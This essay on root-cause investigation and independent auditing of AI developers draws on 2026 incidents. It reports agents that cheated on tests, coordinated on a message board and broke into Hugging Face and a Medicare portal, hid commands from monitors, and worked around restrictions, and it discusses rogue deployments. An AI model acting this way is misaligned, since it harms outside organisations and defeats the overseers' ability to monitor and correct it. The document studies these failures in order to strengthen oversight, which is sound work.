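OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives several causes that pass this test fairly well. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had also rewarded cheating. One agent that had to recreate a hidden program copied the original instead and received a high score. The monitors that read models' reasoning were also not running on these tests.

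An investigator who stopped at the first answer would have recommended patching the flaw in Artifactory that agents had exploited. OpenAI did roughly that on 5 and 6 July. But the agents still had impossible tasks, a habit of cheating and a shared service to communicate through, so they looked for another flaw and found one.

The right correction also depends on why the agents attacked. OpenAI's technical report says that they wanted to find the solutions online. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a scientist from Redwood Research, suggests instead that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. They had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of setting up the message board, but wrongly believed that the program would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's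 shorter account describes this motive too. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would have done little to prevent the attack.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including what drove the agents. These investigations would help because security repairs address only some of the causes. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

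### Weak and strong corrective actions

Many investigations of failures end with "staff were reminded of the procedure". Usually the staff already knew the procedure and broke it because they were busy, the equipment was confusing or the shortcut was easy. A reminder fixes none of these causes. People forget it within weeks, new employees never receive it, and nobody can test whether it worked.

A strong corrective action changes the system so that the mistake becomes impossible or much harder to make. For example, connectors that don't fit the wrong outlet are a stronger safeguard against connecting a patient's oxygen line to the nitrous oxide supply than reminders to staff. In 2015 the National Patient Safety Foundation, an American nonprofit, published a ranking of corrective actions based on one from veterans' hospitals. The ranking puts training, warnings and new policies at the weak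 end, checklists and software improvements in the middle, and physical changes and devices that block an error at the strong end. The foundation advised investigators to recommend at least one action from the middle or strong end.

Investigators often choose weak actions anyway, because they cost little and can quickly be marked complete. Hibbert and colleagues (2018) examined 1,137 recommendations from root-cause analyses at hospitals in Victoria, Australia, and rated 48% weak and 8% strong.

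The same ranking works for AI agents. The invented company whose agent used an engineer's password responded by emailing staff, which is a weak fix. Instructing the agent not to use other people's passwords would also be weak. Training it to respect permissions is better, but this makes misuse less likely and doesn't rule it out. A stronger fix would be to give the agent a temporary credential that works only for its own task and to keep every other credential on systems it can't reach.

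CyberScoop reported that the outside firm Irregular unintentionally gave models internet access during security tests. The instructions said the models were offline, but this did not protect the outside companies. Blocking the connection would have protected them whatever the models had been told.

However, even a change to the system can fail. Agents got around OpenAI's technical repairs of 5 and 6 July in less than two days. OpenAI later made much broader changes. It removed Artifactory from the environment, put high-risk work in virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls, and started monitoring the reasoning of models in training and tests. An agent would now have to defeat several independent barriers, which is better than relying on one that engineers believe is sound.

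### Proving that a correction works

The simplest way to check that a correction worked is to recreate the conditions of the failure and see whether it happens again. The rarer the failure was, the more attempts this takes. If the change had done nothing, it would be surprising to see nine attempts in a row without a failure that used to occur in 30% of them. For a failure that occurred in 1% of attempts, the rule of three calls for about 300 attempts without a recurrence.

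Even if the agent repeats the original task without failing, the company may have fixed only that version of the problem. An auditor should also vary the details, for example by giving the agent a different password in a different place.

OpenAI has done some tests of this kind. It reported that its August monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved at least some of its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the test may overstate how well the new system works. Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* reports that, before OpenAI restored limited access to another model, it replayed situations in which that model had misbehaved. The new safeguards detected significantly more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated the remaining failures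 as low in severity. Outsiders have more reason to believe a company's account of a repair when it also reports what the repair still misses.

### Known faults that people come to accept

Sometimes an organisation detects a failure repeatedly and never corrects it. NASA lost two space shuttles this way. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to touch them. In 1981, after the second flight, engineers found that hot gas had damaged an O-ring. Later flights had similar damage. Each time the shuttle returned safely, engineers studied the damage and concluded that it was within acceptable limits.

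On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended against launching Challenger the next morning, because cold stiffens the rubber seals in the booster joints. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers withdrew the recommendation. One of the joints leaked, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the normalisation of deviance. People who repeatedly accept a departure from what they expected come to treat it as normal. Vaughan found that the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's rules. They formally reviewed the damage and documented their reasons for flying, and each decision looked reasonable given the one before. But 24 flights without a disaster were weak evidence of safety, since by the rule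 of three the risk per flight could still have been as high as about one in eight.

In 2003 NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, to a problem it already knew about. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on 65 of the 79 flights for which investigators had pictures, although the design requirements allowed none to hit the shuttle. After a large piece struck a booster in October 2002, NASA asked for the cause and a correction, but it postponed the deadline until after Columbia's planned return the following February. Foam hit Columbia's wing during launch, and the corrective action was still open when the damage destroyed the shuttle on its way home and killed its crew of seven.

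OpenAI's path to the July breach looks similar in some ways. Staff saw unauthorised messages and internet access in May, decided in June not to stop a run, and restarted tests in July two days after discovering a serious intrusion. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the company's account, blames a team that saw the message board several times and chose not to intervene or tell its superiors. OpenAI puts more weight on poor communication. It says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the message board existed or what it meant.

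These explanations call for different corrections. The company needs firmer rules about when to stop if staff had come to regard the behaviour as normal, and better reporting channels if the news never reached the people in charge. OpenAI's account partly supports both explanations, though the episode took two months rather than years, and the warnings are easier to see afterwards than they were at the time, among thousands of other events.

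One of OpenAI's new rules deals with the first problem well. Responders who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas before Challenger's launch the engineers in effect had to prove that flying was unsafe. If the rule had covered the alert of 19 July and responders had followed it, they would have stopped the runs by about 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets.

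An outsider can look for normalisation by asking for a list of known faults that a company has decided to accept. For each fault, the list should show who accepted it, how often it has recurred since, and what would make the company stop accepting it. Each acceptance should expire after a fixed time, so that someone has to justify it again. A company that says it has no such faults probably isn't keeping track of them.

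### Investigators who do not need an invitation

In the United States, the FAA regulates airlines, and a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. Congress made the NTSB fully independent in 1975 because investigators sometimes have to find the regulator partly at fault, which is hard to do from inside the regulator's own department.

The NTSB can demand records and take control of wreckage. Airlines and manufacturers lend it experts to help establish the facts, but its own staff do the analysis and its board decides the probable cause. Critics have long worried about relying on experts from a company that may be to blame, though few others know the aircraft as well.

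The NTSB can't order anyone to follow its recommendations, but it tracks them in public. The Department of Transportation has to answer a recommendation addressed to it within 90 days, and NTSB staff assess whether the answer and any later action are good enough. A recommendation stays open until they are, or until the NTSB gives up and records it as "closed, unacceptable action". With this label, a regulator can't count a recommendation it refused as one it carried out.

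Even a tracked recommendation can take years to carry out. In July 1996 a fuel tank on TWA flight 800 exploded off New York, killing all 230 people on board. That December the NTSB recommended reducing the flammable vapour in fuel tanks. The regulator, the FAA, did not require this for large airliners until 2008, after years of argument over cost and technology. Throughout that time, though, anyone could see what the NTSB had recommended and that the FAA hadn't done it.

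No AI investigator has comparable powers. METR and Redwood Research came closest in the Hugging Face case, when OpenAI let three of their researchers work at its offices for a total of six days. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice to answer their questions and provide more complete data. The researchers reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, which OpenAI would have had little reason to advertise.

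However, OpenAI decided which dates the researchers could examine, and excluded its own investigation and planned corrections. They could therefore explain much of what the agents did in July, but not why staff let them continue in June or whether the corrections would work. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says the company removed nothing important beyond what the text mentions. The researchers had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable.

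METR accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its conclusions, but admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected its decisions about editing and redaction. The NTSB doesn't face this problem, because it doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate a crash.

### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get private data from an Australian government agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

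Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of old agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address for tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

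About 84 days passed between the breach and the email. The breach went undetected for roughly 55 days, and OpenAI spent the other 29 preparing to tell the victim. It had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account at the end of its investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

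OpenAI's reason doesn't justify the delay, because Services Australia also needed to act. Its vulnerable portal was on the internet throughout those 29 days, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. A two-line warning on 12 August would have let its staff start the repair a month earlier. Services Australia also needs to change how it handles urgent warnings, which shouldn't wait for a daily sweep and then a weekend.

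### Gemini and the three companies

In May 2026, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a security test run by Irregular. The model was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that it guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public code repository in the other two. It stopped each time after identifying the company as real.

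Irregular says it told the affected AI developers in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. Heather Adkins, Google's security chief for engineering, said her team had contacted the three affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Her statement did not explain why the public had to wait nearly two months. If Google warned the companies promptly in July, its response was much better than the delay in telling the public suggests, so an outsider should ask them when they heard.

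Irregular says the break-ins involved the same security problems as the incidents with other developers' models, and that it has since fixed all the known problems on its side. If anyone had noticed Anthropic's January incident at the time and told Irregular, a single correction could have prevented Google's incident in May.

### The false tip to Philadelphia's police

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page for collecting information about unsolved murders, where the model submitted a form suggesting it might know something about a case. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective acted on it.

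Anthropic discovered the tip in late September, about ten weeks later, and told the police on 7 October. The police had known nothing about it until then, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). An auditor should ask why nobody was watching a model that could fill in real forms on strangers' websites.

Anthropic describes most of the behaviour it disclosed that week as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. It says it is changing Claude's training to make this less likely. It has also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which is a much stronger measure while it lasts.

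After its incidents in security tests, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model's action, ends the task and alerts a person when the model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. This earlier correction would probably not have helped in Philadelphia, where the model was expected to be on the internet. A developer that fixes only the most recent kind of failure can keep having new ones with the same underlying cause.

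### Comparing the cases

| Case | Occurrence to detection | Detection to containment | Detection to notice of those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8 days after the first intrusion, though staff saw warning signs in May | 5.5 hours until responders began stopping runs | 1 day |
| OpenAI and Medicare | About 8 weeks | Over before detection | 29 days |
| Google and three companies | About 2 months or more | The model had stopped by itself | Date not given; the public learned after nearly 2 months |
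| Anthropic and Philadelphia | About 10 weeks | Over before detection | 1 to 2 weeks |

OpenAI has also published a case that went much faster. Its monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes, but the run didn't end until about two and a half hours later, so stopping it took about ten times as long as noticing the problem. Monitoring can catch a problem within minutes when it covers the work in question, which it didn't in the slow cases. But an agent can do a lot in two and a half hours. In the July breach, the agents went from commanding one Hugging Face server to controlling parts of several server clusters in under 13 hours.

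| Case | What changed | Who checked the correction, in published accounts | Similar failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Stricter isolation, wider monitoring, the 30-minute rule | OpenAI's own tests and safety committees | Agents defeated the first repair in under 2 days |
| OpenAI and Medicare | Services Australia began repairing the portal; OpenAI's new network limits should also cover such agents | Services Australia confirmed the flaw; no outside check of OpenAI's side | Hugging Face, three weeks later |
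| Google and three companies | Irregular's testing procedures | Irregular, working with Google | Other developers' models in Irregular's tests |
| Anthropic and Philadelphia | Training; internet access suspended for internal evaluations | No outside checker named | False visa applications in May and August |

Most of these similar failures happened before the company noticed the first one, so they are evidence of weak detection more than of weak repairs. The exception is OpenAI's repair of 5 and 6 July, which failed almost at once. The later corrections are only a few months old, and an autumn without similar failures would be weak evidence that they work, particularly where a company has paused the activity that caused the failure. Before Anthropic turns internet access back on or OpenAI resumes its largest training runs, an outsider could ask to see the original failure replayed, with someone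 other than the company choosing the variations.

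## Commissioning an independent audit

A company that tests its own repairs is still judging its own work. A board member, regulator or large customer who wants a second opinion can commission an independent audit. Much of what the auditor can find depends on the contract.

Suppose two honest and competent firms offer to audit the invented company whose agent used an engineer's password. The first would read the monitoring policy and the list of corrective actions, interview staff chosen by the managers, and send its report to those managers for approval. It would find that the company has a policy and has closed every action. The second would draw its own sample of the agent's logs, give the agent the same task again, and publish the result without needing the managers' approval. It would probably find that the agent still uses other people's passwords.

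| Term | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | A regulator or the board assigns her, and managers can't dismiss her | Managers choose among bidders and can switch next year |
| Payment | A shared fund pays a fixed fee that covers the work | The company pays, and the cheapest bid wins |
| Scope | The whole organisation, including internal use of models | One model, or one document |
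| Access | Logs, models and staff that the auditor selects | Material that the company prepares for her |
| Publication | She publishes without needing permission | The company can veto the report or quietly withdraw |
| Redaction | Narrow grounds, and readers learn what kind of evidence is missing | The company can remove anything without trace |
| Standard | Specific enough for a company to fail | "Appropriate" measures |
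| Re-checking | A second team repeats a random part of the work | Nobody looks at the work again |

A strong term in one row often can't make up for a weak one in another. For example, an auditor with full access who needs permission to publish may find a serious danger and be unable to tell anyone outside the organisation.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on choosing, paying and re-checking auditors comes from audits of polluting factories. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat in western India has required many of these factories to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its air and water pollution. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

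In practice, plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were probably not taking them. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to act on and gave them only a cursory review.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

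- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the old system reported paying 24,000 on average.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
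- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system without warning their auditors. This let them compare the auditors' reports with measurements someone else took at the same plants soon afterwards.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in their smoke. In the back-checks, 41% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Many auditors seem to have simply written down a number that would pass without looking suspicious.

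The new system made a large difference across all the pollutants:

| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

A pass was also much stronger evidence under the new system than under the old one. Auditors under the old system passed about 65% of the readings that were really over the limit (29 out of every 44), compared with only about 14% under the new system. If they also passed every reading that was really within the limit, a pass had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 under the old system and about 7 under the new one. A regulator who was 50% confident that a reading was within the limit would have become 61% confident after a pass under the old system and 88% confident after a pass under the new one.

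Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors can't explain all of the difference.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants had made most of the cuts. The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had lost their electricity or water at least once as a punishment. An accurate audit might change much less at a company that nobody can penalise.

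Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They had good reasons to combine them. If only the fee goes up, an auditor can keep the extra money and still take a bribe. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors can win business by being lenient, which weakens the effect of back-checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. The package didn't end false reporting, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

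Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply elsewhere. An AI auditor often has neither the measuring instrument nor the legal limit that a pollution auditor can use. But a second team could still back-check the first team's work by rereading a random 20% of the transcripts the first team cleared, or by rerunning 20% of its tests.

### Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. About three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. Many workers died because exits were locked and windows were barred. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, but the locked exits would have been dangerous in any fire.

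The standard already covered the danger, so widening its written scope would not have helped. RINA, an Italian certification company, issued the certificate but had relied on a local firm to visit the factory. A foreign customer who trusted the certificate was therefore trusting a chain of people, most of whom had never seen the building. Factories usually pay for these audits and often know when the auditors are coming.

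An auditor at an AI company can pick an agent that is running, ask the person on duty to stop it, and time how long that takes. She would learn more from this than from reading the procedure for stopping a dangerous agent, just as someone checking fire safety would learn more by arriving unannounced during a shift and trying every exit than by reading the evacuation plan.

### Auditors on the company's staff

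Many large companies, and nearly all banks, employ their own auditors. The head of internal audit normally reports to a committee of the board, so the managers whose work she examines can't easily silence her. Her team works there all year, can see confidential material without negotiating a contract, and can return months later to check whether a correction lasted. Governance researcher Jonas Schuett has argued that frontier developers need an internal audit function, though he warns that senior managers can capture it.

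Internal auditors mainly help the board. They depend on the company for their salaries and rarely publish anything, so the public can't use their findings. An outsider can still ask who can dismiss the head of internal audit, how many of her findings are still open, and whether any has ever delayed a release. A company with a working internal audit function should be able to answer the same day.

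The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded in 2023, treats third-party assessment as a complement to a developer's own work. Developers know their systems best, but the weakness of this approach is that they usually decide when they need outside help and from whom.

Another part of the company could commission the audit. thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an external review of the risk report but had not done so for the August edition. If the trust chose the auditor, she would at least not owe her contract to the managers who wrote the report.

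### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits of the same company can differ greatly in how much they prove, and a reader who sees only the word "audited" can't tell how much that is. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far the auditor had to take the company's word. They recommend AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say nobody can yet carry out an audit at the two highest levels.

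The last two columns of the table apply the levels to the invented company and are not part of the proposal.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What she could find | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the company's information about a particular system | In a test, the agent still uses other people's passwords | Failures in systems or logs that the company didn't offer |
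| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements, across the whole company | Staff read only 50 of 400 alerts a week and closed an action without testing it | Records that someone had deliberately altered |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across all relevant systems and processes | Disagreements between the incident files and the computers' own records | A careful deception involving many people |
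| AAL-4 | Enough checks to rule out any deception that matters | A false set of logs made for the auditor | Dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for |

The levels deal best with dishonesty, but many serious failures don't involve any. Anthropic did not know that its filters were off for its contractors' conversations, so an auditor who relied on the company's own description of its filters would have repeated the mistake. She could have found the gap by asking for a list of every route into the models and checking whether the filters were running on each one. She would probably need AAL-2 access to do this, and she would have to think of asking for the list.

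Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before taking a job with a company they have audited. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but could not influence its conclusions. Because an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions change. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as a board set up after the Enron scandal oversees American accountants.

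Several of the proposal's many authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, so they stand to gain from more audits. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and their work explains why they know so much about the contracts.

### METR's changing terms

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, has worked under several kinds of contract and describes their terms more openly than most evaluators do. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read both the full and redacted drafts of Anthropic's report, so it could comment on what Anthropic had removed. In this kind of review, METR critiques the company's argument instead of gathering its own evidence.

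A review can still find weaknesses. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought several steps in the argument were weak. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. After Anthropic prepared changes, METR published its original review alongside an updated one, so readers could see that Anthropic's first draft had fallen short.

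In the February to March 2026 pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR gathered much more evidence of its own. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

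The four companies had no right to approve the published report, but any participant could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. Perhaps none did, but if six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, the public would have read a report on the other four without knowing that any had withdrawn.

Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says its need for good relationships with the companies affected its choices. It challenged relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. METR stands by its conclusions, but a customer choosing between two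 developers would have wanted to see them compared.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced much closer access for METR, a third-party evaluator. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that six METR staff had received company computers, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Embedded evaluators like these can notice things that nobody thought to write down.

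METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report came out five days later, on 20 October, but under the older, weaker terms. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

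METR's reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

A company's veto over publication makes good news in a review less believable, because readers can't know how many bad reviews the company blocked, but it makes bad news more believable. Anthropic could have stopped this criticism and chose not to, so the review's publication is fairly good evidence of the company's openness, though much weaker evidence of how well its monitoring works.

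On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models.

| METR's work | What it could see | What the company could do | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, February to March | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Leave silently or redact its own information | Conclusions and evidence, with some details missing |
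| Review, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact | The whole review |
| Assessment, 5 November | Test scores of unreleased models, internal training metrics, interviews with researchers | Decline requests or redact | The main conclusions, without most of the best evidence |

The assessment made with the best access is the one outsiders are least able to check. Access and publication are separate terms of an audit agreement, so a company can improve one without improving the other.

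### What the November redactions removed

Anthropic gave METR information for this assessment from 12 August to 29 October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a discrepancy between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, which no outsider could have found alone. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and wrote that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

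Most of the METR team thought that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Their main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers can examine that analysis, but not most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had it removed.

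METR had the right to say that material was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is far better than removing material without saying so, since readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

There are good security reasons for some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of its computing resources and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic lets evaluators see this material so that they can publish their conclusions instead of the material itself.

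Anthropic gave a different reason for the November redactions, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers speed up. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. If a less careful competitor used the information to catch up, everyone might be in more danger. But a company that cared only about profit would hide the same information, so an outsider can learn very little about Anthropic's motives from the redactions.

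One solution is to produce several versions of the report. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, executives and in some cases regulators should receive the full text, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. The contract could also require a reason for each redaction, refer disputed ones to someone the company doesn't employ, and set a date for reconsidering them. Details of a training method may lose their commercial value within a year, but the working details of a weapon would have to stay secret for much longer.

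### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work.

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture. Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, and it deserves some credit for saying so. But Accenture has the same problem as the auditors in Gujarat, where a firm that reported bad news risked losing its next contract. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers believing that AI is safe.

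In October, Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole passes that test easily. If Anthropic paid it $1 billion over five years, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Faculty is much smaller, though, and could come to depend heavily on one client.

The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000. That was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was the biggest client of the Houston office that did the audit. Enron went bankrupt the next year, after its accounts turned out to be badly misleading. To judge whether an evaluator is independent, a board should therefore ask how much the team doing the work and its lead partner depend on the company.

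Paying for audits from a pooled fund would help only if the developers who contribute to it also gave up choosing their evaluators. If each developer still picks its own, evaluators will still compete to please developers, even though the fund pays them. If the fund assigns evaluators instead, they won't lose work by writing a harsh report.

METR does not accept payment for this kind of work, but an auditor can lack independence for other reasons. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because it has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. He quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Rules for accountants would probably disqualify people with such ties from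 an audit.

Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority, while METR's team depends on Anthropic's continued invitation. Gyges's flat "no" goes too far, however, because evaluators whom a company can remove may still find things out while they are there. METR found fault with Anthropic's February report, doubted the company's methods for detecting misalignment, and showed that its August claim about the speed of research was less informative than it should have been.

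Working with several evaluators would make Anthropic less dependent on any one group's friendships and blind spots. It is also working with SecureBio and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. However, if each evaluator sees a different part of a company's work, each part is audited only once. At least two evaluators need to examine the same part separately.

### Auditing without an agreed standard

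A financial auditor can check a company's books against thousands of pages of accounting rules. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" and "verifying" AI safety, because no comparable rules exist for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies' claims about this risk are too vague to prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control.

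She would rather have outsiders investigate the important questions as scientists do, by forming hypotheses, looking for evidence in many ways and publishing as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists outside the industry could help decide what the standards should be. Open evidence would also let readers judge the evaluators, so a company would gain less from hiring a friendly one. She admits this has limits. METR's Hugging Face report described its methods but did not include the researchers' prompts or code.

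The November assessment shows that her approach is hard to follow when a company can remove the evidence. Readers of the assessment have to trust METR's judgement, which is what she wants to avoid.

Her objection is strongest for broad claims such as "the risk of catastrophe is low". An audit can already settle many narrower questions, such as whether the filters ran on all the traffic and whether anyone reproduced the original failure after the repair. The auditor can answer them from the right records, without a general theory of AI risk.

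For now, a company could commission an audit to check a list of specific factual claims, each of which could turn out to be false. It could then commission an investigation into the larger questions, with a report that gives the evidence for and against each answer. Combining the two under one heading is risky, because readers may assume the auditor has verified the conclusion about catastrophe as firmly as the list of filters.

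### When evaluators fail

Outside evaluators can cause failures as well as find them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins, all of which happened in tests that the same outside partner had built. The incident that AISI reported happened during its own testing.

An evaluator with deep access is also a tempting target for thieves. In an August security update, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen one of its API keys, a code that gives access to AI models, and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time. It treated both events as near misses and spent more on security.

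METR disclosed these events when it could probably have kept them quiet, as one would hope from an organisation that asks companies to be open. It had also begun checking whether any agents had attacked outsiders during its own tests, and an initial scan found no evidence of this. But a developer that gives an evaluator nearly the same access as an employee should apply the same security rules to both, because the audit could otherwise create a new way to steal the model.

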